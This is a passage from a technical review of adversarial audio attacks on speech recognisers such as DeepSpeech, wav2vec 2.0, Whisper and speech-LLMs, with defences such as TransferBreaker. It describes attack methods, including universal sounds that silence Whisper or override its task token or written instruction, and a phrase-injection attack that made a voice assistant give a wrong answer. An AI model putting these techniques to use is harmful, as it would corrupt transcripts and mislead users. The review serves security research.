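Training with the same seed made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small random variations in graphics processors' calculations, which give two otherwise identical training runs different weights. They also tried PGD, which can continue well past the point where the recogniser first outputs the target. It produced 239,968 recordings that the source model transcribed as the target with confidence above 0.9, and again none transferred.

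These totals overstate the evidence because many of the recordings are successive versions from the same search. Even so, the Carlini-Wagner test covers 1,078 combinations of 98 recordings and 11 phrases, and no successes in that many independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.3%. The result is strong for DeepSpeech and for targets unrelated to the original speech, but it covers only one architecture.

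Some perturbations did transfer when the target transcript was close to the original. Abdullah and colleagues used the recogniser's second most likely transcript as the target, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The attack transferred 6.5% of the time with quiet noise and 40% with loud noise. With the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. Some of this transfer may be ordinary error, because similar recognisers tend to make similar mistakes on noisy speech. A test with random noise of the same loudness would show how much of the transfer is ordinary error.

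According to Olivier and Raj, a follow-up, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), studied a model that recognises short spoken commands and found that recurrent layers and vocabulary size were among the factors that limit transfer. Both are plausible, because a recurrent layer carries any difference between two models forward to later frames, and a larger vocabulary gives the second model more outputs it could produce instead of the target.

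The CommanderSong attack was already one apparent exception. It was computed on a Kaldi model but also worked on the commercial recogniser iFlytek, though not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, which would mean the two recognisers shared most of their weights. They couldn't confirm this, but later experiments make it more believable.

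### Louder, sturdier perturbations

In a survey from about the same time, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues reject the conclusion that transfer almost always fails. Several of them had worked on CommanderSong, and they attribute its success on iFlytek instead to the random noise in its search, which made the perturbations more robust. In their view, a perturbation transfers if it contains strong features of the target phrase, and this matters more than how similar the two models are.

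To test whether an attack on one recogniser works on others, researchers ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, adding the noise model from *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, a method for attacks through a loudspeaker. They hid ten everyday commands in two-second song clips and saved a version every ten steps, up to 150 versions per command. Five of the ten commands transferred to at least one other recogniser.

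| Command | Versions that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also worked on Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

DeepSpeech 0.3.0 gave almost the same results as 0.2.0. For the other five commands, the target recognisers picked up fragments at best, such as "one one" from "call nine one one".

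The table supports the claim that similarity between models does not decide whether an attack transfers. "Turn off the light" worked on Microsoft's recogniser 87 times out of 92 but never on the next version of DeepSpeech, even though that version is more similar to the model the attack was built on.

However, the perturbation was loud, with between 25% and 64% of the song's amplitude (signal-to-noise ratios of about 4 to 12 dB). At that level it may have begun to sound like the spoken command, which any good recogniser would pick up. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that with clips of one or two seconds, DeepSpeech spread the letters of "weather" over time much as it did for synthetic speech. With four-second clips, the pattern was less like speech. They also note that DeepSpeech can recognise "weather" in a sound lasting about 120 milliseconds, too short for a person to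 say the word.

If the sound has to resemble real speech to work on another recogniser, a listener may also recognise the command, which would defeat the purpose of the attack. Only a listening test on these clips could show whether listeners do recognise it.

Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's top five, so some of their successes would not have triggered the command. Their results probably differ from those of Abdullah and colleagues because Chen's team searched for perturbations that survive distortion and Abdullah's did not. The success criterion doesn't explain the difference, since Abdullah's team also checked the top ten transcripts and found no successes. Loudness may not fully explain it either. The PGD attack on the DeepSpeech copies allowed changes of up to 5%, and if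 that means 5% of full scale, the noise could have been as loud as ordinary speech.

In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues used the code from *Devil's Whisper*, the attack on commercial devices, to build an attack on Kaldi, a hybrid HMM recogniser. They made recordings of two commands, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", that worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services. This shows that an attack built on such a recogniser can work on a commercial system, but two commands are too few to estimate how often it would.

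### From one architecture to another

Quiet attacks transfer no more easily between architectures than between copies of the same architecture. Żelasko and colleagues tested targeted attacks built on DeepSpeech 2 against the Espresso transformer, and vice versa. The target WER was near 100% in both directions, meaning the second recogniser transcribed almost none of what the attacker wanted.

Olivier and Raj tested more pairs and included untargeted attacks. The table shows the word error rate (WER) when they computed PGD noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB on one recogniser and tested it on another. It also shows the target WER for the Carlini-Wagner attack, where a low figure means success.

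| Attack computed on | Tested on | What the two share | WER under PGD | Target WER under Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, attention | training data | 14.13% | 95.83% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, attention | training data | 34.28% | 108% |
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, attention | the trained encoder | 121% | 85.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | the pretrained encoder | 80.01% | 48.15% |
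| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | the pretrained encoder | 84.38% | 61.11% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | type of pretraining | 45.89% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | type of pretraining | 37.46% | 62.65% |

Targeted attacks almost completely failed to transfer between the separately trained LSTM and transformer, but untargeted attacks raised the LSTM's error rate by about 9 percentage points and the transformer's by about 30.

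Noise from the LSTM hurt the transformer more than noise from the transformer hurt the LSTM. This doesn't show that transformers are more fragile, because the result also depends on how specific the noise is to the model it came from, and the table has only one pair in each direction.

The comparison of decoding methods showed that PGD noise transfers between the two LSTM recognisers because it disrupts the output of the encoder they share. Targeted noise still failed to produce most of the target words when transferred, so sharing a complete encoder isn't enough for a targeted attack to transfer reliably if the decoders turn the same vectors into text differently.

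### Recognisers with the same pretraining

Two wav2vec 2.0 base models were an exception. They started from the same pretrained encoder and were then trained on different amounts of transcribed speech, 100 hours and 960 hours. When a targeted attack was built on either model, roughly 40% to 50% of the target words appeared in the other's transcript. Olivier and Raj believed this was the first targeted attack to transfer between speech recognisers, although the louder attacks on commercial services could also be considered the first.

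With a target WER of 48%, about half the command is still wrong, which would often make it useless. But the attack was the standard Carlini-Wagner search, with nothing designed to help it transfer. On these models, that search leaves noise at about 35 dB, within the range Olivier and Raj call imperceptible.

They also showed that the attacker needs neither of the finished recognisers. The pretrained encoder outputs a sequence of vectors c(x) for a recording x, before anyone has taught it to write text. The attack looks for noise that moves these vectors as far as possible:

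maximise over δ the value of ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖², with δ inside a fixed limit

Computing the noise this way requires no transcript. At 20 dB, noise computed on the public base encoder raised the word error rate to 82.28% on the model with 100 hours of transcribed speech and 96.36% on the one with 960 hours. At 30 dB, the rates were 28.64% and 48.79%. The same noise had little effect on the transformers without pretraining, which had word error rates of 8.43% and 12.85% at 20 dB. The two LSTMs had rates of about 23%.

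It also barely affected wav2vec 2.0 large, which has a different size and its own starting weights. At 20 dB, that model got 9.95% of words wrong. This suggests that shared starting weights explain most of the transfer. Olivier and Raj conclude that the wav2vec 2.0 architecture and its pretraining also contribute, because targeted noise computed on the large model partly transferred to a base model, with a target WER of 62.65%. In the other direction, the target WER was 91.4%, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from a single pair of models.

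In *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022; workshop version 2023), Olivier, Abdullah and Raj achieved targeted transfer between recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, with up to 80% accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. They varied parts of the training separately in an ablation study and identified self-supervised pretraining as the main cause. Transfer had previously been only partial, but this best-case result was high enough for an attacker to use.

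### Private versions of public models

By 2026, developers often built private recognisers by fine-tuning public ones. They download a model such as Whisper, continue training it on speech from one language or industry, and keep the new weights secret. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects the private model. Their attacker has the original public model, never queries the private one, and wants only to ruin the transcript.

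The study fine-tuned four recognisers on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice. The attack ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the public version. No sample could change by more than about 4.5% of the speech's root-mean-square amplitude, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or higher. The table gives word error rates averaged over the three languages. The last two columns show results for the same attack after two kinds of defensive training.

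| Private model | Decoding method | No attack | Attack from the public model | With ordinary adversarial training | With TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | attention | 15.6% | 93.4% | 48.4% | 27.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | attention | 15.7% | 83.4% | 43.4% | 26.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 18.3% | 100.4% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| MMS-1B (Meta) | CTC | 15.9% | 93.1% | 38.0% | 26.4% |
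| Average | | 16.4% | 92.6% | 42.8% | 27.8% |

Transferred attacks raise error rates far more than ordinary noise does. On Polish speech, the transferred attack raised the fine-tuned Whisper medium's error rate from 9.6% to 86.7%. Babble noise at 15 dB raised it only to 12.9%, even though the noise had about four times the amplitude of the attack.

Models with attention decoders and models with CTC were about equally vulnerable. Unlike the other two families, Whisper was pretrained on transcribed speech, so untargeted transfer does not require self-supervised pretraining. Starting from the same public weights appears to be enough.

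More fine-tuning gave little extra protection. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the error rate under attack fell by only four to five percentage points and was still about 82%. A developer therefore can't count on fine-tuning with a large private dataset to protect a model from the attack.

The type of error depended on the decoder. The CTC models mostly lost words or broke them into fragments, while Whisper often looped or wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one Portuguese example, Whisper transcribed a sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. A reader who didn't know what the speaker had said would have no reason to suspect that transcript.

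Nafez and colleagues call the noise nearly imperceptible. They base this on software that estimates speech quality, which scored the altered recordings 3.0 out of a maximum of 4.5. They acknowledge that people may hear a faint hiss in the pauses.

All these attacks are untargeted. They could hide a conversation from automatic monitoring or spoil a court transcript, but they don't show that an attacker can make a private Whisper model output a chosen command. Nafez and colleagues point out that a recogniser proven to keep the right transcript under any small change would also resist targeted attacks, but they don't offer such a proof and didn't test targeted attacks.

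### Training against the public model

Ordinary adversarial training computes each attack on the model being trained. If the attacker can only use the public model, this protects against many attacks that will never happen. TransferBreaker instead starts from attacks on a frozen copy of the public model.

For small perturbations, the difference is easy to write down. Ordinary adversarial training approximately minimises

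L + ε × ‖∇L‖₁

while training on attacks from the public model approximately minimises

L + ε × (∇L · u)

Here L is the private model's loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the audio, and ε is the limit on the change to each sample. The direction u contains the sign of each element of the public model's gradient, which is the direction in which the attacker would change each sample. Suppose a recording has two samples, the private model's gradient is (0.3, 0.2), and u is (1, −1). The ordinary method penalises 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the most damage any attacker could do. The other method penalises 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, the damage this attacker would do, and leaves the model freer to fit the speech.

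On Polish, this change alone reduced Whisper medium's error rate under attack to 22.4%, compared with 44.0% for ordinary adversarial training. But it does not protect against attacks in the other directions, and an attacker who trained a substitute with the same defence and built the attack on that substitute raised the error rate to 57.6%.

Nafez and colleagues therefore added two more parts. For about half the training examples, they compute the noise from the gradients of both models. The private model's share rises from 5% at the first of ten steps to 50% at the last, which favours noise that works on both. They also add a penalty on the encoder's vectors:

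(1/d) × ‖h_private(x + δ) − h_public(x)‖²

Here h is the encoder's output and d is the number of values in it. The penalty keeps the private model's vectors for an attacked recording close to the public model's vectors for the clean one. Removing the penalty raises Whisper medium's error rate on Polish from 24.2% to 28.4% when the attack is built on the public model.

The defence raises the average error rate on normal speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, though ordinary adversarial training raises it further, to 20.3%. The defence also takes a lot of computation. One pass through the training data takes 5.2 hours for Whisper medium on a single graphics card, compared with 2.9 hours for ordinary adversarial training and 25 minutes for plain fine-tuning.

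### When the attacker knows the defence

The 27.8% figure applies to an attacker who doesn't know the developer used TransferBreaker, or doesn't respond to it. A better-informed attacker can apply the same training method to the public model and attack the resulting substitute. Nafez and colleagues trained such substitutes on audiobooks, which differ from the private model's training data. Across three Polish and Portuguese models, the average error rate was 43.1%, up from 24.0% with the basic attack on the same models.

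For Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0, they also tested attackers who knew more. The table averages the results over both languages.

| What the attacker has | WER of the defended model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17.0% |
| The public model | 25.9% |
| The public model and the training method | 44.6% |
| The public model, the training method and the private training data | 49.1% |
| The private model's weights | 57.8% |

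Knowing the method helps the attacker far more than having the private data, and a developer should assume that attackers know any published method. The defence still helps against this attacker. Without it, the simplest attack from the public model would raise the average error rate of these four recognisers to 91.6%.

But TransferBreaker's advantage over ordinary adversarial training almost disappears. Against attackers who trained a substitute, ordinary adversarial training gave an average error rate of 45.0%, two points worse than TransferBreaker. Nafez and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so a gap that small could be due to chance. When attackers had access to the weights, the two defences were within 0.6 points of each other in every test.

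The substitute trained on the private data differed from the private model only in its random seed, like most of the DeepSpeech copies that Abdullah and colleagues tested. The attack built on the substitute came within eight to nine points of one with full access to the private model, while theirs transferred only when the target transcript was close to the original. This difference is partly because their attacks were targeted. Their copies also started from different random weights, while the substitute and the private model started from the same public model.

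## How vulnerable are Whisper and recognisers built on language models?

Whisper handles ordinary noise much better than an older transformer recogniser of similar size, but an attacker with its weights can still ruin its transcripts with noise at about 1% of the speech's amplitude. Special tokens steer its decoder, and researchers have found short sounds that override them. Recognisers built on language models have a similar weakness. CTC models have no such tokens, but in 2026 an attack that adds a phrase to the transcript worked just as well on them.

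### What is different about these systems

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech in many languages, roughly 700 times the 960 hours used to train most of the recognisers compared so far. The models range from "tiny", with 39 million weights, to "large", with 1.55 billion. All sizes except large also come in an English-only version.

Like other attention encoder-decoders, Whisper writes one token at a time. Before it starts, the software gives the decoder a few special tokens that don't stand for any sound. They mark the start of the transcript, name the language, and set the task, which is either to transcribe the speech or to translate it into English. The decoder finishes by producing an end-of-text token. The probability of a text y for a recording x is

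P(y | x, T) = P(y₁ | x, T) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, T) × … × P(y_M | y₁, …, y_M₋₁, x, T)

where T stands for the special tokens given at the start and M is the number of tokens in the text. T and x are both just inputs to the same network. Whisper follows the task token because the token always matched the desired text during training, but no separate rule enforces it. A sound that shifts the probabilities far enough can outweigh it.

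In the newest designs, such as SALMONN and Qwen-Audio, a general language model writes the transcript. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The model receives them with a written instruction, such as a request to transcribe the recording. The instruction can be any text, so these systems can do many more tasks than Whisper, and an attacker can try to trigger more behaviours.

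A CTC model has no task token, no instruction and no end marker.

### Ordinary noise and computed noise

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether Whisper's tolerance of noise extends to adversarial noise. They attacked nine Whisper models and a SpeechBrain transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. They ran PGD for 200 steps on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 2,000 steps on 17 recordings, with "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as the target transcript. In the table, ".en" marks the English-only models.

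| Model | Weights | WER, no attack | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB | Targets produced | Average SNR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 165M | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 17 of 17 | 37 dB |
| tiny.en | 39M | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB |
| base.en | 74M | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 92.8% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
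| small.en | 244M | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 67.2% | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB |
| medium.en | 769M | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| tiny | 39M | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 74M | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 244M | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 769M | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
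| large | 1,550M | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

White noise as loud as the speech raised the large model's error rate to 32.6%. Adversarial noise with a hundredth of that amplitude produced a slightly higher error rate.

The multilingual small model is the closest match to the SpeechBrain transformer in size and accuracy. Under white noise it did far better, with an error rate of 52.0% against 89.1%, but under PGD at 35 dB the two performed equally. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training gave it no extra robustness to untargeted attacks. The match isn't perfect, because the SpeechBrain model was tested on the kind of speech it was trained on, but a large benefit from Whisper's extra training data would probably still have shown up.

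Larger Whisper models made fewer errors under PGD. They may be somewhat more robust, but the attack used 200 steps for every size, which may be too few to find the most damaging noise for a model with 1.55 billion weights. The transferred attacks on fine-tuned versions of Whisper medium used louder noise and raised its error rate above 90%.

The targeted results suggest that multilingual models are harder to control than English-only ones, since the attack failed more often on them and needed louder noise. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help models resist the attack. The evidence is thin because each model was tested on only 17 recordings. The 95% interval for the attack's success rate is 31% to 74% on the small model (9 successes) and 59% to 94% on the large model (14 successes).

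The noise levels for the biggest models are also hard to interpret. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the SNR is above 30 dB, but it reports average SNRs of 29.5 dB for the medium model and 26.6 dB for the large one. Both averages are below that threshold, so either they include failed attacks or the success counts include attacks at or below 30 dB.

The standard Carlini-Wagner attack worked poorly on Whisper because the first token was especially hard to change. Doubling that token's weight in the loss solved the problem. The sounds that make Whisper transcribe nothing or switch tasks also depend on what the decoder outputs first.

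### Attacking the language detector

If the user doesn't specify a language, a multilingual Whisper model detects it before transcribing. Language detection is a single choice from a fixed list, like image classification, so it is much easier to attack than a transcript. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD to make Whisper medium detect the wrong language, with a perturbation 45 dB below the speech, or about 0.6% of its amplitude.

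The tests used 100 recordings in each of seven languages, with English, Tagalog and Serbian as the false languages. The word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian it could reach 75% or more, and for English and Italian it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. Whisper's output for the rarer languages was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true language and the false one.

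A single perturbation, computed from 70 sentences to make the recogniser identify any recording as Serbian, raised error rates by 20 to 40 points at about 40 dB. A developer who knows the language in advance can set the language token directly, which should remove most of this risk, but a service that accepts any language can't do this.

### Sounds that silence Whisper

If the end-of-text token comes first, Whisper's transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for one short sound that has this effect when it comes before any recording:

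maximise over s the product over recordings x of P(y₁ = end of text | s followed by x, T)

Researchers computed a 0.64-second adversarial sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings. These sounds silenced Whisper on 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

The attack failed mostly on long recordings. With the medium model, the recordings on which it failed averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the rest, and the attack still cut their transcripts to 25 words. Nearly all the errors were deletions, so the remaining words were mostly unchanged.

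Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first token's probability was to small changes in each part of the audio. When the attack succeeded on the medium model, the probability was about 24 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech. When the attack failed, it was about 2.6 times as sensitive to the speech as to the added sound. The attack therefore seems to work by drawing the decoder's attention away from the speech, as in the earlier experiments with universal perturbations on an attention model.

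The sounds also worked on speech unlike the audiobooks used to compute them. On TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings, each silenced its model at least 92% of the time. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating. The sound for the tiny model worked on 94% to 99.9% of recordings, depending on the language, but the one for the medium model worked on only 11% to 51%. The attack had maximised the probability of the end token after the transcription token, which probably explains why changing the task weakened it.

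Sounds computed for one size of Whisper silenced no recordings when tested on another size. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end-of-text token having no natural sound. Training makes every model connect the word "zoo" with roughly the same sound, but it doesn't make different models connect the end token with the same sound. When the researchers compared the tokens' positions in the models' vocabularies, the end token's position relative to ordinary words varied more between models than ordinary words' positions did. A single sound computed for four English-only models together worked on tiny and medium but never on base or small.

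The paper calls the sound imperceptible but reports no listening test. It limits the sound's amplitude to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. A sound that stays near this limit is only about 8 dB quieter than speech of typical loudness, and no speech plays at the same time to mask it. A listener would probably hear a short burst of static, though many would ignore it.

Every attention decoder needs some way to stop, so the weakness is not unique to Whisper. Lu and colleagues had already used one sound to silence a much smaller attention model almost every time. The attack nearly always failed against their CTC model, which has no end token.

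### Switching from transcription to translation

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same kind of added sound to override the task token. They set Whisper medium to transcribe French speech, then looked for a sound that would make it produce the same English translation as in translation mode.

The table shows the results for three versions of the attack. The English column gives the average probability that the output is English, according to a language-detection program. BLEU measures how much the output's wording overlaps with a reference translation, and higher is better.

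| Whisper's setting and attack | Amplitude limit | Length of sound | English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, no attack | | | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe, weak attack | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe, medium attack | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe, strong attack | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate, no attack | | | 100% | 17.4 |

Under the strong attack, Whisper translated about as well as if the user had asked for a translation. However, ordinary audio runs from −1 to 1, so the strong attack's amplitude limit of 2.0 is effectively no limit. The weak attack has the same length and amplitude as the sounds that silence Whisper, but it switched Whisper from transcription to translation for fewer than half of the recordings. Changing the task therefore seems harder than stopping the transcript.

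The attack almost always either worked completely, with Whisper writing only English, or failed completely, with Whisper writing only French. This could be because Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. Suppose the task token makes a French first word 1,000 times as likely as an English one, and the added sound reverses those odds. The decoder would then write an English word, which would make a French word unlikely to come next, so the attack would only need to change the start of the output. Raina and Gales report the pattern but didn't test this explanation.

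The strong attack also worked on German, Russian and Korean, with English probabilities of 95% to 98%, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones, partly because Whisper sometimes transcribed the attack sound. In 167 Russian recordings it began the translation with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared only once without the attack.

An attacker can only switch a model to tasks it has learned, so the risk grows with the number of tasks the model can do. For Whisper that means translation into English, which a user would notice quickly.

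### Overriding a written instruction

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to systems in which a language model processes the speech. It reports sounds that either silence the model or make it ignore its written instruction and do a different task, with success rates above 95%. Using a large general language model therefore doesn't remove the weakness found in Whisper.

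The paper also describes selective attacks, which silence the model only for speakers of a particular gender or language. Such an attack would be hard to notice in routine testing, because the system would seem to work normally on recordings from an unaffected group.

### Thirteen recognisers under one attack

GhostPrefix (Liu et al., 2026) extends these attacks beyond Whisper. It uses a short sound, computed once for each model, to add a chosen phrase to the start of the transcript ("steering"), replace the whole transcript with a chosen sentence, or cause as many errors as possible. In the tests on audio files, the added phrase was "Give me a wrong answer" and the replacement sentence was the one about evil.com.

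The paper reports average success rates of 97.6% for steering and 93.4% for replacing the transcript, and an average word error rate of 118% for the untargeted attack. It describes the evaluation as covering 13 models from four families, but only the steering test includes all 13. The other two tests cover eight models, none of which uses CTC. Averaging the published results for those eight gives a 94.4% success rate for replacement and a 117% word error rate for the untargeted attack, slightly different from the reported averages.

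The table shows the average results for each family. OmniASR is Meta's recogniser for over 1,600 languages, and its CTC and LLM versions have the same speech encoder.

| Family | Decoding method | Models | Phrase added | WER in the rest of the transcript | Transcript replaced | WER, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | CTC | 3 | 96.9% | 2.9% | not reported | not reported |
| OmniASR-CTC | CTC | 2 | 99.7% | 3.1% | not reported | not reported |
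| OmniASR-LLM | transformer decoder, token by token | 2 | 99.97% | 2.1% | 91.6% | 166% |
| Whisper | attention | 6 | 96.4% | 15.1% | 95.4% | 101% |

The decoding method made almost no difference to steering. The attack succeeded 98.0% of the time on the five CTC models and 97.3% of the time on the other eight. The two versions of OmniASR give the best comparison because they share an encoder, and the attack succeeded more than 99.5% of the time on both at each size tested.

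Liu and colleagues argue that decoders like Whisper's are "uniquely susceptible" to sounds played before the speech, because each token depends on the ones before it. Their own steering results don't support this. An attacker can add a phrase without suppressing any speech, because the added sound only has to produce the phrase during its own time steps, which CTC allows.

CTC limits how short the adversarial sound can be. "Give me a wrong answer" has 22 characters including spaces, but wav2vec 2.0 outputs about 50 symbols a second, so it can output only about 12 in a quarter of a second. When Liu and colleagues shortened the sound to that length, the attack failed on every recording with both wav2vec 2.0 models they tested. It also failed almost completely on two Whisper models, although an attention decoder has no such fixed limit.

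The CTC models also transcribed the real speech after the added phrase more accurately than Whisper did. In this attack, that accuracy harms the user, because an otherwise correct transcript is less likely to arouse suspicion.

In the steering test, Liu and colleagues used longer and louder sounds for the four larger Whisper models than for the other models. The success rates therefore don't measure how hard each model is to fool, and a Whisper model and a CTC model with the same rate may differ in robustness.

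In the untargeted test, Whisper's error rate was close to 100% at every model size. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so the attack may often have made Whisper return no text, but the paper doesn't break the errors down by type. OmniASR-LLM's error rates were 151% and 181%, so it must have added many words that nobody said.

Testing Whisper only with an untargeted attack that tries to change the output tokens would overstate the robustness of the largest models. That attack produced error rates of 16.4% on Whisper large-v3 and 7.5% on the faster large-v3-turbo. When the attack instead tried to move the encoder's vectors as far as possible, the rates were 103.4% and 101.3%. On Whisper base and medium, both versions produced error rates of about 100%.

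GhostPrefix doesn't settle how recognisers built on general language models compare with the rest. Liu and colleagues say they target these recognisers and name SALMONN and Qwen-Audio as examples, but they tested neither. Their results class OmniASR-LLM as an encoder-decoder.

### Attacks through a loudspeaker

Liu and colleagues also played their sounds aloud near a laptop that was recording someone else's speech. They tested two Whisper models and one OmniASR-LLM model but no CTC model. On average, the chosen phrase appeared in 91.5% of attempts and the chosen sentence replaced the transcript in 89.5%. Success rates fell to between 73% and 83% in a moving car. The loudspeaker was within 20 centimetres of the laptop in the indoor tests, so they don't show that the attack works from across a room.

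The attack sounds imitated everyday noises such as a phone notification, with limited success. Twenty listeners rated how natural each clip was from 1 to 5. Genuine sounds averaged 4.1 and the attack sounds 2.4 to 2.9, depending on the model, even though the researchers had told the listeners that every clip was a normal recording.

Two demonstrations show how an added phrase can affect other software. In one, a voice assistant that used Whisper received "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and answered Albuquerque. In the other, a note-taking program recorded that next week's meeting had been cancelled, though nobody at the meeting had said so.

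Zoom's transcription service didn't transcribe the added phrase during the first demonstration. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the sound doesn't resemble a spoken command. The omission also suggests that an attack computed for one recogniser didn't transfer to another, which matches earlier results on targeted attacks.

For CTC, the most recent evidence from a real room is much weaker. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) attacked wav2vec 2.0 by altering a recording and playing it through a portable speaker. In the best case, the model produced the exact target sentence in four of ten plays, and its WER against that target was 9%. Listeners still heard the perturbation as noise.

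The attack was unexpectedly more successful with a penalty for audible noise. Without the penalty, the same method never produced the exact target sentence, and the target WER was 44%. But the search ran for 11.5 hours with the penalty and one hour without it, so the extra computation may explain the improvement. Each result comes from ten plays of one recording, with one speaker and one microphone.

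The gap between 40% here and about 90% for GhostPrefix is weak evidence about CTC, because the attacks differ. Protopopov had to override existing speech with a perturbation spread through the recording, while GhostPrefix plays a separate sound that doesn't have to be masked by the speech.

### A language model on the attacker's side

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use a language model in the attack rather than in the recogniser. An attacker trying to disrupt live speech can't compute noise for words that haven't been spoken yet. Their attack therefore transcribes the start of a sentence and uses Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict the next words. A separate network then uses the audio, the transcript and the prediction to produce three seconds of noise.

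The attack targeted wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, using noise with 10% of the speech's amplitude. It raised the word error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%. The same attack network without any text raised it to 15.2%, and an earlier method for live speech raised it to 12.2%.

These figures probably exaggerate the value of guessing the next words. When the network received wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of those words instead of a guess, the error rate was only 23.5%. The text input may therefore help for some reason other than correct prediction. PGD caused an even lower error rate, 17.0%, although it had the whole recording. It could have used the same noise as the new method, so it must have missed much better solutions.

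The best result also assumes that the attack takes no time to compute, but Xie and colleagues measured an average of 0.6 seconds. With a one-second delay, the error rate averaged 17.0% with the text and 14.2% without it across the four lengths of opening speech they tested, so the language model still raised the error rate, but by less than three points.

The same noise raised the error rate of HuBERT, another CTC model with self-supervised pretraining, to as much as 19%. It had almost no effect on Whisper small, which had error rates of 4.1% to 4.9%, compared with about 4% for clean speech. Three other attacks, including a universal perturbation, also failed to transfer to Whisper.

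Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's architecture. Its decoder can use the surrounding words to fill in a damaged passage, its encoder processes clean speech on both sides of the noise, and it uses different input features from wav2vec 2.0. But Whisper also had far more training data, and it was the only attention model they tested, so the experiment can't identify the cause. Whisper is also not robust to noise computed for Whisper itself. In Olivier and Raj's tests, a Whisper model of the same size got 75.4% of words wrong with noise less than a fifth as strong, though that noise covered the whole recording instead of three seconds.

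## Does the same defence protect every architecture?

Researchers have tested few defences on more than one kind of recogniser, and those defences usually helped some recognisers more than others. Random noise, for example, disrupted targeted attacks on a recurrent recogniser far more than those on a transformer. But whether the attacker knew about the defence often mattered more than the type of recogniser. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account when computing the perturbation, and some defences that looked strong against ordinary attacks mostly failed against adaptive ones.

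### Adding random noise

Slight random noise can make a Carlini-Wagner perturbation fail. Randomised smoothing uses this by adding Gaussian noise to every recording before the recogniser transcribes it. For classifiers, the method can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain L2 norm changes the result. Żelasko and colleagues mostly limited the largest change to any sample instead, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

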